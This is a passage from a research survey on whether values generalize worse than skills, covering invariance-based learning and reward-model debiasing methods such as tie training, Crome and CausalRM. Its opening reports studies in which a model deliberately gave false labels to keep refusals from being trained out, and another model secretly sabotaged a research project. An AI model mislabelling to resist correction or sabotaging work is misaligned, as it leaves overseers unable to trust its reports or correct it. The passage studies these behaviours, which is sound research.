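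Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, kept the required skill constant more strictly. They gave models transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the stated consequence was reversed, it did so in 3.3%. The transcripts were identical in both conditions, so the model could evidently read them correctly.

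This is good evidence that a model can have a skill and not use it, though the judges didn't simply lack values. The AI in the transcripts had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and the judges put their concern about these harms ahead of reporting the label honestly.

In one of Lynch and colleagues' longer tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce misconduct and developed this one largely using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the results to rank models.

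### How the studies compare

| Study | Same shift for skill and value? | Equal training signals? | Equal head start? | Common scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | No, the probing shifts targeted known errors | Partly, some tests shared training data | No, the untrained model did worse on probing shifts | Yes, accuracy relative to ability |
| Burns and colleagues | No, the teacher changed instead | Partly, all labels came from weak models | Not controlled | Yes, share of the gap recovered |
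| Barzdukas and colleagues | Yes, only the label changed | No, one reward covered both | Built in by the researchers | Partly, one accuracy score |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Partly, both spread to new mathematics | No, clean for the skill and ambiguous for the value | Not controlled | No, accuracy and a sycophancy rate |
| Vaid | No separate test of skill | Not controlled | Not controlled | No, cheating only |
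| Lynch and colleagues, labelling test | Yes, one sentence changed | Not controlled | Not controlled | Partly, one labelling score |
| Anthropic, incidents | No | Not controlled | Not controlled | No |

The biggest gap in these studies is that none taught a value with a training signal known to be as clean as the one for the skill. Their results therefore fit both the claim that values generalize worse and the simpler claim that anything taught with a worse signal generalizes worse.

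### The missing experiment

A customer-service assistant could provide a fairer test. The skill would be calculating a late-return fee with a formula the company invented. The value would be preferring to repair goods rather than replace them when the customer would accept either. Pretraining should help little with either, which researchers could check by measuring both before training the assistant on them. A script can verify the fee and the chosen action, so neither needs a human rater.

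Both signals would also contain a proxy that works equally often in training. In 99% of the training chats, the correct fee would equal a flat 10% of the price, and repair would be the cheaper option. In the remaining 1%, only the real fee formula and the real preference would earn the reward. The researchers would then move the assistant from chat to customer accounts, where each proxy fails in half the cases, and score the fee and the choice in the same transcripts. Another copy of the model, trained directly on account work, would supply the best achievable rate for (S − Z)/(T − Z).

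Repeating the experiment with different amounts of label error would separate the possible explanations. In one version both signals would be clean, and in another both would have 10% wrong labels. In a third, only the value's signal would have 10% wrong labels, which is closer to ordinary training. If the value kept less of its gain only in the third version, signal quality would explain the difference. If it kept less even with matched signals, values themselves would seem to generalize worse.

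The researchers cannot match the two tests on temptation. The company could reward the assistant for closing cases quickly, which would tempt it to replace goods instead of repairing them. A similar reward for quick fee estimates would test whether the assistant prefers accuracy to speed, which is also a question about values. The researchers should therefore make the main comparison without such pressure and then add it in steps, to measure how much of any value failure comes from temptation.

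One skill and one value might not be representative, so the experiment would need many such pairs, each trained with several random seeds. Suppose values keep on average 10 percentage points less of their gain than skills do, and this difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs. With 5 pairs, the standard error is about 9 points, so a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 20 pairs, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points, which is small enough to detect the difference more often than not. Researchers could afford this by using small open models, then repeat a few pairs on a leading model.

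## What causal and invariance-based learning can identify

If values generalize badly because reward signals contain false proxies, one remedy is to train systems to ignore the proxies. That requires telling a proxy from the intended feature before the system fails. Researchers in causal inference have proposed doing this by looking for relations that stay the same when circumstances change.

### Why causes are stable

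Suppose a company wants to predict how satisfied its customers are. A correct refund makes customers more satisfied, and satisfied customers are more likely to write a thank-you note, so both the refund and the note predict satisfaction. Then the company expands into a country where nearly everyone writes thank-you notes out of politeness. The note is now a poor predictor of satisfaction, but a correct refund still has the same effect.

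Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this principle into a statistical method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between them and the outcome stays the same whatever happens to other variables, as long as nothing changes how the outcome responds to its causes. The method takes data from several *environments*, such as countries or time periods. It tests whether each set of candidate variables has the same relation to the outcome in all environments, and reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

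The researcher doesn't need to know what changed between the environments. The method may miss some causes, but with high probability every variable it reports is a cause. If the environments are all identical, every set of variables can pass, including the empty set, so the method reports nothing.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes the sets that pass in principle as exactly those that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. This holds only if the environments disturb the effects, since otherwise the thank-you notes would look as stable as the refunds, and also disturb the causes, since otherwise nobody would notice if the model left one out. A passing set can include an irrelevant variable, such as the customer's shoe size, but this does little harm because shoe size adds no information once the model includes the causes.

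The test works less well on real data. Patel tried two natural designs, which wrongly rejected stable sets 49% and 100% of the time, although the intended error rate was 5%.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set of variables is impractical for text or images, which don't come with a short list of meaningful variables. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed that a network should learn the stable features itself. The network computes a representation Φ of the input, and a predictor w uses Φ to predict the outcome. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

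minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment

The sum favours accuracy. The constraint means that nobody could improve w by refitting it to one environment alone.

Their first example has one cause, x₁, and one effect, x₂, of an outcome y:

- x₁ is random, with variance σ²
- y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²
- x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

Here x₁ could stand for the refund, y for satisfaction and x₂ for the warmth of the thank-you note. In one environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. Ordinary regression then gives these weights:

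| Variables used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

A regression on both variables weights each by how reliable it is as an estimate of y. x₁ differs from y by noise with variance σ², and x₂ differs from y by noise with variance 1. The weight of x₂ is therefore σ²/(σ² + 1), which changes with the environment. Only the regression on x₁ alone has the same weight in both environments.

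Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both environments produces a pooled model that gives x₁ a weight of 1/16 and x₂ a weight of 15/16. Its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for a model that uses only x₁, so minimizing training error strongly favors relying on the effect, x₂. But if the company enters a country where σ² is 10 and the noise in thank-you notes has a variance of 100, the pooled model's error rises to about 88, while the error of the model that uses only x₁ is 10.

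Because the constraint is hard to enforce directly, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. In their practical version, Φ itself makes the prediction and w is a single number fixed at 1:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The derivative is zero if making all predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that environment. For the model that uses only x₁, it is zero in both environments. For the pooled model it is about +0.59 in one and −0.59 in the other, because the predictions are slightly too strong where σ² is 10 and too weak where it is 20. The constant λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes nonzero derivatives. In this example, the model that uses only x₁ scores better on the objective than the pooled model only if λ exceeds about 41.

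In its strict form, the older method of Peters and colleagues would reject even x₁ here, because satisfaction is noisier in one environment than in the other. Invariant risk minimization requires only that the best prediction stay the same across environments, so the noise can differ.

### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough to expose one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that, for a linear model of classification, invariant risk minimization needs more training environments than there are features whose link to the label varies. Otherwise, a model can use a combination of those features whose link to the label looks stable across the training environments.

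Suppose a company trains a model to recognize good answers, and length and politeness are both spurious features. In chat, good answers average +1 on length and +3 on politeness, while bad ones average −1 and −3. In email, the figures for length and politeness are swapped. Each feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages +4 for good answers and −4 for bad ones in both. If the features are equally noisy in both environments, a model that uses the sum satisfies the constraint. It also has a lower training error than a model that ignores both features, so it scores better on the objective. If good answers in text messages average −3 on length and +1 on politeness, the sum averages −2 and the model penalizes good answers. Including text messages in training would have exposed the problem.

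Answers from a language model can differ in hundreds of irrelevant ways, which by this count would require hundreds of suitably different environments. A later paper, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), derives a similar number as a sufficient condition but notes that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simple structure. *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) finds that two environments can be enough in some cases, though the number needed grows with the number of variables if each environment changes only one of them. A developer may therefore gain more from a few environments that differ in many ways than from many that each differ in one.

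Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more pessimistic result for non-linear models, which include neural networks. They construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on almost all of the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it relies on the spurious features as heavily as an ordinary model would. If the link between those features and the label has reversed, it can be wrong on nearly every example. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective would not rule it out, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

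### Results on standard tests

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares ordinary training with eight alternatives, including invariant risk minimization, which both researchers had previously worked on. They trained 45,900 networks on seven sets of images. In each test, they held back one kind of image, such as cartoons, and trained on the other kinds. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the images held back, invariant risk minimization 66.0%, and the best alternative 67.2%.

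Invariant risk minimization did much better than ordinary training on one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label, but only when the researchers chose the training settings using images from the test environment. It then reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When they used only images from the training environments, both scored about 52%. So the method can find a better rule, but a developer who has no data from the new situation may not know which settings to use.

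The averages are a weak test of the method's main claim. In the other six datasets, the relationship between images and labels probably didn't depend on the kind of image, so there may have been little spurious correlation to remove.

More recent work has not reversed the result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that researchers found the same pattern on later benchmarks. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) point out that, in practice, no single predictor is generally optimal in every environment unless the features have been trained for that purpose. Their method also works when no such predictor exists, and it performs as well as the best existing methods.

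*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that most existing methods generalized poorly on datasets with strong spurious correlations, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's own method also used a small number of unlabelled examples from the new situation, and it improved accuracy by 38.9% on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds. However, an earlier comparison on ten datasets found that using such examples often failed to improve on ordinary training. Even so, some data from the new situation may help more than a better way of comparing the old ones.

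### Robust agents need a model of the world

Invariance methods try to make a system robust. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, meaning a description of what influences what and how strongly. They count an agent as robust if it makes near-optimal decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment, without retraining. An observer can use these decisions to reconstruct the causal relations that affect the agent's success. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has a correspondingly small error.

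The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. For example, suppose an assistant approves or refuses refund claims. Approving a genuine claim earns 1 point, approving a false one loses 1, and refusing earns nothing, so the assistant should approve when a claim is more likely than not to be genuine. An observer tells it that someone has replaced a share q of the claims with false ones, and raises q until the assistant stops approving. If it stops at q = 0.375, the observer can infer from this behaviour that 80% of ordinary claims are genuine, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Similar tests with other changes recover the rest of the causal model.

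The theorem concerns what an agent has learned about the world and does not identify the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function, which measures the agent's success, and they exclude changes to it. An agent that does well by the intended measure after every change to its environment is pursuing the intended goal as far as anyone can tell, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it. An agent with a proxy goal could meet the same conditions if the utility function measured success at the proxy.

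Richens and Everitt also prove that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions for any goal that depends on the variables in the model. This supports part of Soares's argument. Agents need an accurate model of the world to be robust, whatever their goal, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to end up with one particular goal.

However, the proof requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. An agent that copes with changes to fewer variables may have learned only part of the causal model. The proof also applies only when the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, as in classification. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends it.

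### What counts as an environment for values?

To apply invariance to a value, a developer has to choose an outcome to predict and decide which differences count as separate environments. Both choices are fairly easy for the skill of calculating refunds, because the outcome is the correct amount and the same rule applies to all customers in all seasons. For fairness, the outcome a developer can record is usually someone's rating.

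When the environments are different tasks, invariance-based learning can remove a feature that merely accompanies what raters reward, but not one that they reward by mistake. Suppose the same people rate an assistant's answers about refunds and about deliveries, and good answers tend to be long for refunds and short for deliveries. The method can then remove length, because its link to the ratings differs between the tasks. But if the raters also give polite answers a higher score in both tasks, politeness really does cause higher ratings. A method that looks for the causes of ratings will correctly keep it, even if it makes no difference to how fairly the assistant treats anyone.

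Using raters as environments can expose some of those mistakes. However, Peters and colleagues started from the principle that the outcome responds to its causes in the same way in every environment, and replacing the rater changes that response. Only what the raters have in common remains stable, and that may include a bias.

For example, suppose one group's ratings equal quality + 0.3 × length + 0.2 × jargon, and another's equal quality + 0.3 × length − 0.1 × jargon. If jargon is unrelated to quality and length, invariance removes jargon but leaves length with a weight of 0.3. Adding a thousand raters with the same taste for length would not change this, because length would still have the same weight in every environment. This is why the guarantee from Ng and colleagues requires that no spurious feature influence every rater.

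Comparing raters from different cultures could reveal biases that everyone in one culture shares, though some mistakes are common to many cultures. But it could also lead an invariance-based method to discard part of a real value. Suppose customers in one country find an assistant's blunt refusal respectful, while those in another find it insulting. The link between bluntness and good treatment differs between the countries, so a method that keeps only stable links would teach the assistant to ignore bluntness, even though it matters to customers in both. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a similar problem in image recognition, where information specific to one kind of image can help a classifier with new kinds, as long as the classifier avoids the spurious part.

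A better description of the value can solve this problem. "Refuse in a way the customer will find respectful" is good advice in both countries, while "refuse bluntly" is not. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) discusses a parallel in physics. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about the length of an object, but they agree about the space-time interval, a quantity that combines distance and time.

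Lopez-Paz writes about factual truth and draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations. For values, most of the difficulty is in deciding which transformations are admissible. Lopez-Paz also cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that choosing the relevant features of a problem amounts to choosing the transformations that leave it essentially the same. A developer who treats two countries as two environments for one idea of fairness has already assumed that nationality alone is not a reason to treat customers differently. A developer who adds local custom to the description assumes that custom can be such a reason.

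Both assumptions may be right, but they are moral judgements that the developer has to make and cannot derive from the data. With enough context, even "do whatever local raters approve of" becomes a stable rule, and it would fit the ratings perfectly in a country whose raters approve of cheating foreigners.

Invariance is therefore most useful when the recorded outcome is correct and only the features that accompany it are misleading. This situation is more common for skills than for values, as are good automatic checks.

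### What behaviour reveals about preferences

A developer could try to infer what people value from what they do, instead of asking them for ratings. This would work for the imaginary refund assistant. An observer who did not know its scoring could replace all the claims with a known mixture of genuine and false ones. If the assistant stopped approving once fewer than 60% were genuine, the observer could conclude that it weighs a wrong approval 1.5 times as heavily as a right one. But this works only because the assistant always does what its scoring favours, and people often act against their own preferences.

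Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. A reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns R into behaviour, with all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. Suppose a rater always picks the more confident of two answers. There are at least four explanations:

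- The rater wants confident answers and chooses well.
- The rater wants accurate answers and mistakes confidence for accuracy.
- The rater wants to avoid confident answers and always chooses badly.
- The rater wants nothing in particular and picks confident answers by reflex.

Watching the rater in more environments does not show which explanation is correct, because each can fit every choice the rater would ever make. But once an AI adopts the inferred reward and pursues it with its own, better planner, the explanation determines whether it tries to sound as confident as possible, tries to be accurate, avoids confidence or does nothing in particular.

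Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest one does not reveal what a person wants. Reversing both the reward and the planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, leaves the behaviour the same and adds very little to the program. An explanation of a person's behaviour is therefore about as simple as one that gives them the opposite wants. The explanation that a person acts by reflex is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour.

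A realistic explanation has to include many details of human bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that such details make the realistic explanation more complex than the absurd ones. A preference for simplicity would then favour an absurd explanation over the realistic one.

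They conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People use such assumptions when they guess one another's wishes, and they often agree, but not always. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also differ about which choices between gambles are rational.

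An AI may still be able to learn human values despite this result. A language model learns from text in which people explain what they wanted, admit mistakes and regret choices, so it can learn the usual assumptions along with the behaviour. Someone still has to decide that those explanations are a better guide than, for example, the choices people regretted. Testers can also still measure what an AI's own behaviour favours, because this doesn't require separating its reward from its planner.

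The problem is smaller for skills with an answer key, because the developer doesn't have to work out what anyone wants. To teach fairness, by contrast, the developer may trust careful ratings over quick ones when the two disagree. That is a sensible normative assumption, but collecting more ratings of both kinds would measure the disagreement more precisely without showing which kind is closer to what the raters value.

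## Invariance methods applied to reward models

Developers can build an assumption about what matters in an answer into the training data, by adding examples that show which differences between answers to ignore. They can also build it into the reward model, by letting its score depend on only part of the information in an answer. Researchers tried both approaches in 2025 and 2026.

### Training on ties

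Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which changes only the data. The developer collects ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways. The developer then picks the "winner" of each tie by coin flip and adds these pairs to the ordinary comparisons.

Training on random labels reduces any preference the model has between the two answers. Suppose β is 1 and the model scores the longer of two equally good answers 1 point higher. If the label favours the longer answer, training widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. If it favours the shorter answer, training narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude σ(1), or 0.73. Both labels are equally likely, so on average the gap narrows until it reaches zero. Because the answers are equally good, training can close the gap only by reducing the weight on length and on whatever else differs between them.

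The coin flips cancel out, so ties do not change μ, the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. They do change Σ, the matrix of average products of those differences. If ordinary comparisons make up a share α of the training set, the equation for the weights becomes

(Σ + ((1 − α)/α) Σ_tie) w = (2/β)μ

Σ_tie is the same kind of matrix for the ties, and its only nonzero entries are for spurious features. Ties therefore have the same effect as making length vary more without making it better at predicting the winner.

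In the earlier numerical example, preferred answers were on average 0.4 higher in quality and 0.3 higher in length, and the model gave quality a weight of 0.35 and length a weight of 0.23. Suppose the developer adds one tie for every three comparisons, and the answers in each tie differ by 3 units of length. This adds 3²/3 = 3 to the variance of length, which rises from 1 to 4. Up to the same common factor as before, the weights are now

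w_c = (4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3)/(4 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.39 and w_s = (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4)/(4 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.06

An answer that is one unit worse but two units longer than its rival used to score about 0.1 higher, and now scores about 0.3 lower. The model's agreement with raters falls slightly on pairs like those in training, from 67.7% to 66.5%. In the new setting, where preferred answers are shorter, agreement rises from 56.3% to 63.5%, close to the 65.5% of a model that uses only quality.

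The hotel experiment gave similar results. When ties made up 30% of the data, accuracy stayed at 92% on pairs like those in training. It rose from 64% to 87% on pairs where the link between a hotel's merits and the irrelevant details was reversed. The extra data alone does not explain the gain, because the same number of ties with little contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy only to 77%. Ties also raised accuracy to about 70% for the neural network that had stayed near 25% however much data it received.

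A developer could instead add comparisons in which the shorter answer is better. But that requires identifying length as the problem, and too many such pairs would make the model penalize long answers, as some newer reward models already do. As *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* points out, ties stop changing the weight on length once it reaches zero. They also reduce the weight on features that nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

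### Choosing the ties

Some ties are much more useful than others. A tie between answers that the model already scores equally changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then use it to score a pool of candidate ties and keep those with the largest gap between the two answers' scores. If the spurious differences follow a certain normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 is then about twelve times as useful as one with a gap of 0.5.

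On a new version of the hotel task, a small Llama model ranked only 30.5% of pairs correctly once the correlations were reversed. Adding 500 randomly chosen ties raised this to 74.6%, and adding the 500 with the largest gaps raised it to 92.1%. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 59.3% with 500 random ties and 68.4% with 500 selected ties. In a single run on the hotel task, adding 2,000 ties raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy from 12.7% to about 82%.

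These figures come from models trained from scratch with the ties included. Continuing to train a finished model with ties worked less well. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel pairs was 80.2% after continued training, compared with 95.3% after training from scratch. The average squared score gap between hotels that differed only in irrelevant details fell from 27 to about 0.5 with training from scratch but rose to 33 with continued training. A model can therefore do better on a test with reversed correlations while its scores remain just as sensitive to the false proxy.

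In both tasks, the researchers made ties by changing details they knew to be irrelevant. They say it is an open problem how to build a useful pool when nobody knows which feature is spurious.

### Naming the core features instead

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that lists the core features, so it doesn't need a list of the spurious ones. A language model names the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. Each rewrite is paired with its original. Because one of the two is clearly better, the pair teaches the reward model to respond to that attribute.

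Rewriting an answer to be clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs can teach a preference for length too. Crome therefore attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If both answers explain a late refund and the new question is about volcanoes, neither is any use, and the longer one should not score higher. The tie loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. This is the average loss for the two possible coin flips in tie training, so it is also smallest when the gap is zero. From all the new pairs, the researchers keep only those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

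In Crome's theoretical analysis, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The analysis assumes that each rewrite changes a single core attribute and that spurious features do not depend on core ones. The second assumption fails when making an answer clearer also makes it longer, which is why the method needs ties in practice.

The ties may also teach the reward model to ignore features that matter. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not cover an earlier method that builds ties from answers to other questions, because such answers can also differ in core features. Crome's ties could have the same problem when a core feature matters whatever the question is. For example, an insult still matters in an answer about the wrong subject, so labelling a polite and an insulting answer as equal teaches the reward model to ignore insults.

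If this problem is serious, it did not show in the safety results. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the best version of Crome reached 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, the earlier method that builds ties from answers to other questions. Crome's largest gain over RRM was on safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%. Across six combinations of base model and reward model type, Crome's average was always higher than RRM's, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, but it did slightly worse on ordinary chat in five of them.

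Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models on versions of the benchmark with paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant additions. Crome was more accurate than RRM and the ordinary model on 21 of the 23 changes. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to its score on the unchanged benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its lead on altered text comes from being more accurate in general.

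The researchers then used the reward models to choose among several answers from the same language model, and GPT-4 judged the choices. With 4 answers per question, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 14%, and called the rest ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. More answers give a biased reward model more chances to pick a bad one, so a growing advantage would be good evidence of robustness, but Crome's advantage stayed at about two to one. On a separate safety test, its lead in avoiding harmful answers did grow with the number of answers, without many more refusals of harmless requests.

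### Separating features inside the reward model

CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues developed for mathematics and dialogue, leaves the comparisons as they are and changes the reward model. The network first turns a question and answer into a list of numbers. An encoder splits this list into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the reward. Training combines several pressures:

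- The causal part should predict which answer the raters preferred while containing as little other information as possible.
- A second predictor tries to guess the raters' preference from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
- The two parts together should contain enough information to reconstruct the original list.

None of these pressures distinguishes a good reason for a preference from a bad one. If length predicts the ratings, training favours keeping length in the "causal" part, and only the limit on how much information that part may contain counteracts this. In practice the limit seems to be effective. On mathematics answers, the average reward hardly changed with length (its standard deviation across groups of answers of different lengths was 0.03), while other reward models clearly penalized longer answers.

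In the flattery test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on pairs where the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 points lower for InfoRM and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits information but does not split it into causal and non-causal parts, so most of CausalRM's protection may come from the limit rather than the split.

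Ng and colleagues' method, CARD, comes with a guarantee of a similar separation but requires more information. In one version, the developer supplies a measurement of the spurious feature, such as length. Under assumptions about how the text arises and how strongly the measurement affects it, the method can recover everything in the text that is statistically independent of that measurement. This stops the reward model from relying on length, but it also discards any core feature related to length, such as thoroughness. The other version, which compares raters, fails if they all share a bias and requires every rater to respond to every core feature.

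The experiments tested only the version with a known spurious feature. In one experiment, users asked a question and suggested an answer, and the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to some replies, mostly correct ones. They then varied how often the phrase went with a correct reply. The method's worst accuracy across these tests was 63%, which is poor for a reward model but clearly better than the 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. Both models used text representations from BERT, which was seven years old at the time.

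### Who decides what counts as core?

Each method relies on some source to answer this question. Tie training relies on whoever judges two responses equally good, and Crome relies on a language model. CausalRM uses the original ratings, and CARD uses either a named spurious feature or the overlap between raters.

Deciding which features are part of fairness or kindness takes a moral judgement, as it did with blunt refusals in different countries. Suppose one developer sees warmth as part of treating customers well, while another sees it as padding and labels warm and cool replies as ties. With the second developer's labels, the calculation that cut the weight on length from 0.23 to 0.06 would also cut the weight on warmth, and it would not show that the developer had made a mistake.

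Small errors in judging ties do little harm, because near-ties work almost as well as exact ones and random labels keep the judge's bias from affecting which answer is marked as the winner. But systematic errors can preserve the bias that the ties are meant to remove. Suppose judges favor length so much that they call two answers tied when one is one unit worse and two units longer. Training on such ties pushes the two answers' rewards together, and the rewards are equal when w_c = 2w_s. A large number of these ties would therefore push the weight on length towards half the weight on quality.

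Tie training therefore addresses the problem of learning the wrong goal from correct ratings, and does not repair the ratings.

Crome's results suggest that the choice of judge can matter even on standard benchmarks. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points when a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash for naming attributes and rewriting answers. On contested questions, a stronger model would produce more convincing rewrites, but it would still have to rely on some view of what makes an answer good.

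### Can rewriting separate flattery from kindness?

The flattery tests for CausalRM and CARD both use a fixed phrase, which anyone can delete without changing the rest of the answer. Real flattery is harder to isolate. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to check a complaint letter that describes the damage well but leaves out the order number. It could reply in three ways:

- "This is a perfect letter."
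- "You describe the damage clearly. Add the order number so they can find your case."
- "Add the order number."

The first reply is false praise, so a rewriting model with access to the letter can reasonably mark it as worse than the second. The same words would have been honest if the letter had been perfect. A reward model trained to ignore all praise would treat both cases alike, but a rewriting method that compares the praise with the letter could separate flattery from kindness.

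It can't settle how to label the second and third replies. Both are true and give the customer the necessary advice. Someone who thinks encouragement is part of kindness would prefer the second, while someone who thinks it wastes the customer's time would call them a tie or prefer the third. CARD with a measure of praise as its spurious feature would go further and discard any kindness that tends to come with praise.

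Rewriting may also change an answer's substance when the developer meant to change only its style. Srivastava and colleagues avoided paraphrases in their main method partly for this reason. For example, making the third reply gentler might turn "Add the order number" into a suggestion that the customer overlooks.

A better test would use letters of known quality and replies that vary warmth and accuracy independently. A good reward model would penalize inflated praise but, if the developers had decided that warmth matters, still respond to warmth among honest replies. The fixed-phrase tests cannot measure whether it does both, because a reward model that ignored all warmth would pass them.

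### From less biased scores to better behaviour

A method can make a reward model less biased without improving the behaviour of a model trained on its scores. And that model can behave better on familiar tasks but still pursue a proxy goal after a shift. The experiments measured these three outcomes to very different degrees:

| Method | Less biased reward model | Better-behaved trained model | Less goal misgeneralization after a shift |
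|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Yes, in tasks with known or planted proxies | Only in choosing between two given answers | Partly, with reversed correlations in the same small tasks |
| Crome | Yes, on standard and altered benchmarks | No, it selected answers from an unchanged model | No |
| CausalRM | Yes, for length and a planted phrase | Yes, in mathematics and dialogue | No, new question sets did not test for a proxy goal |
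| CARD | Yes, for planted correlations | No | No |

CausalRM provides the best evidence on the second outcome. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model with CausalRM and another with an ordinary reward model. On familiar types of mathematics problems, the CausalRM-trained model solved 74.0% and the other solved 67.8%. On other problem sets, they solved 89.6% and 83.1%. In conversations on unfamiliar question sets, a language model acting as judge preferred the CausalRM-trained model's answer 51% of the time and the other model's 16%. However, the flattery test measured only the reward models, so it does not show that the CausalRM-trained model flattered users less.

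The same experiments show why the outcomes need separate measurements. InfoRM's reward model picked the better mathematics answer 66.1% of the time, nearly as often as the ordinary reward model (67.9%). But training a language model on InfoRM's scores reduced the share of problems it solved from 66.9% to 48.0%. Predicted reward and actual accuracy diverged during training because the language model exploited the reward model's errors, which an accuracy test on fixed pairs of answers had barely detected.

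There is much less evidence on the third outcome. CausalRM's gains on unfamiliar problems could come from better skill, since nobody tested whether the models' remaining errors followed a proxy goal. The hotel task includes a known proxy that fails after the shift, and ties made the model rely on it less. But ranking two hotel descriptions takes one step, so the task cannot show whether an agent would find new ways to pursue the proxy, as the mouse did in mazes it had never seen.

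## Training environments that expose the wrong goal

A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is always in one corner can learn to go to that corner instead of seeking cheese. It would learn to seek cheese if enough of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. But developers often don't know which situations are missing from training, because they don't know which proxy goal the agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose analysis of distinguishing levels explains how a proxy can survive training, propose using an algorithm to search for those situations.

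### Regret

The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best achievable return minus the return the policy gets. If the shortest route to the cheese earns 0.9 and the mouse's route earns 0.7, the regret is 0.2. A mouse that runs to an empty corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.9. When the cheese is in the corner, the same behaviour has no regret. A policy that competently pursues a proxy therefore has high regret only in levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, and a search for high regret can find those levels even if no one has identified the proxy.

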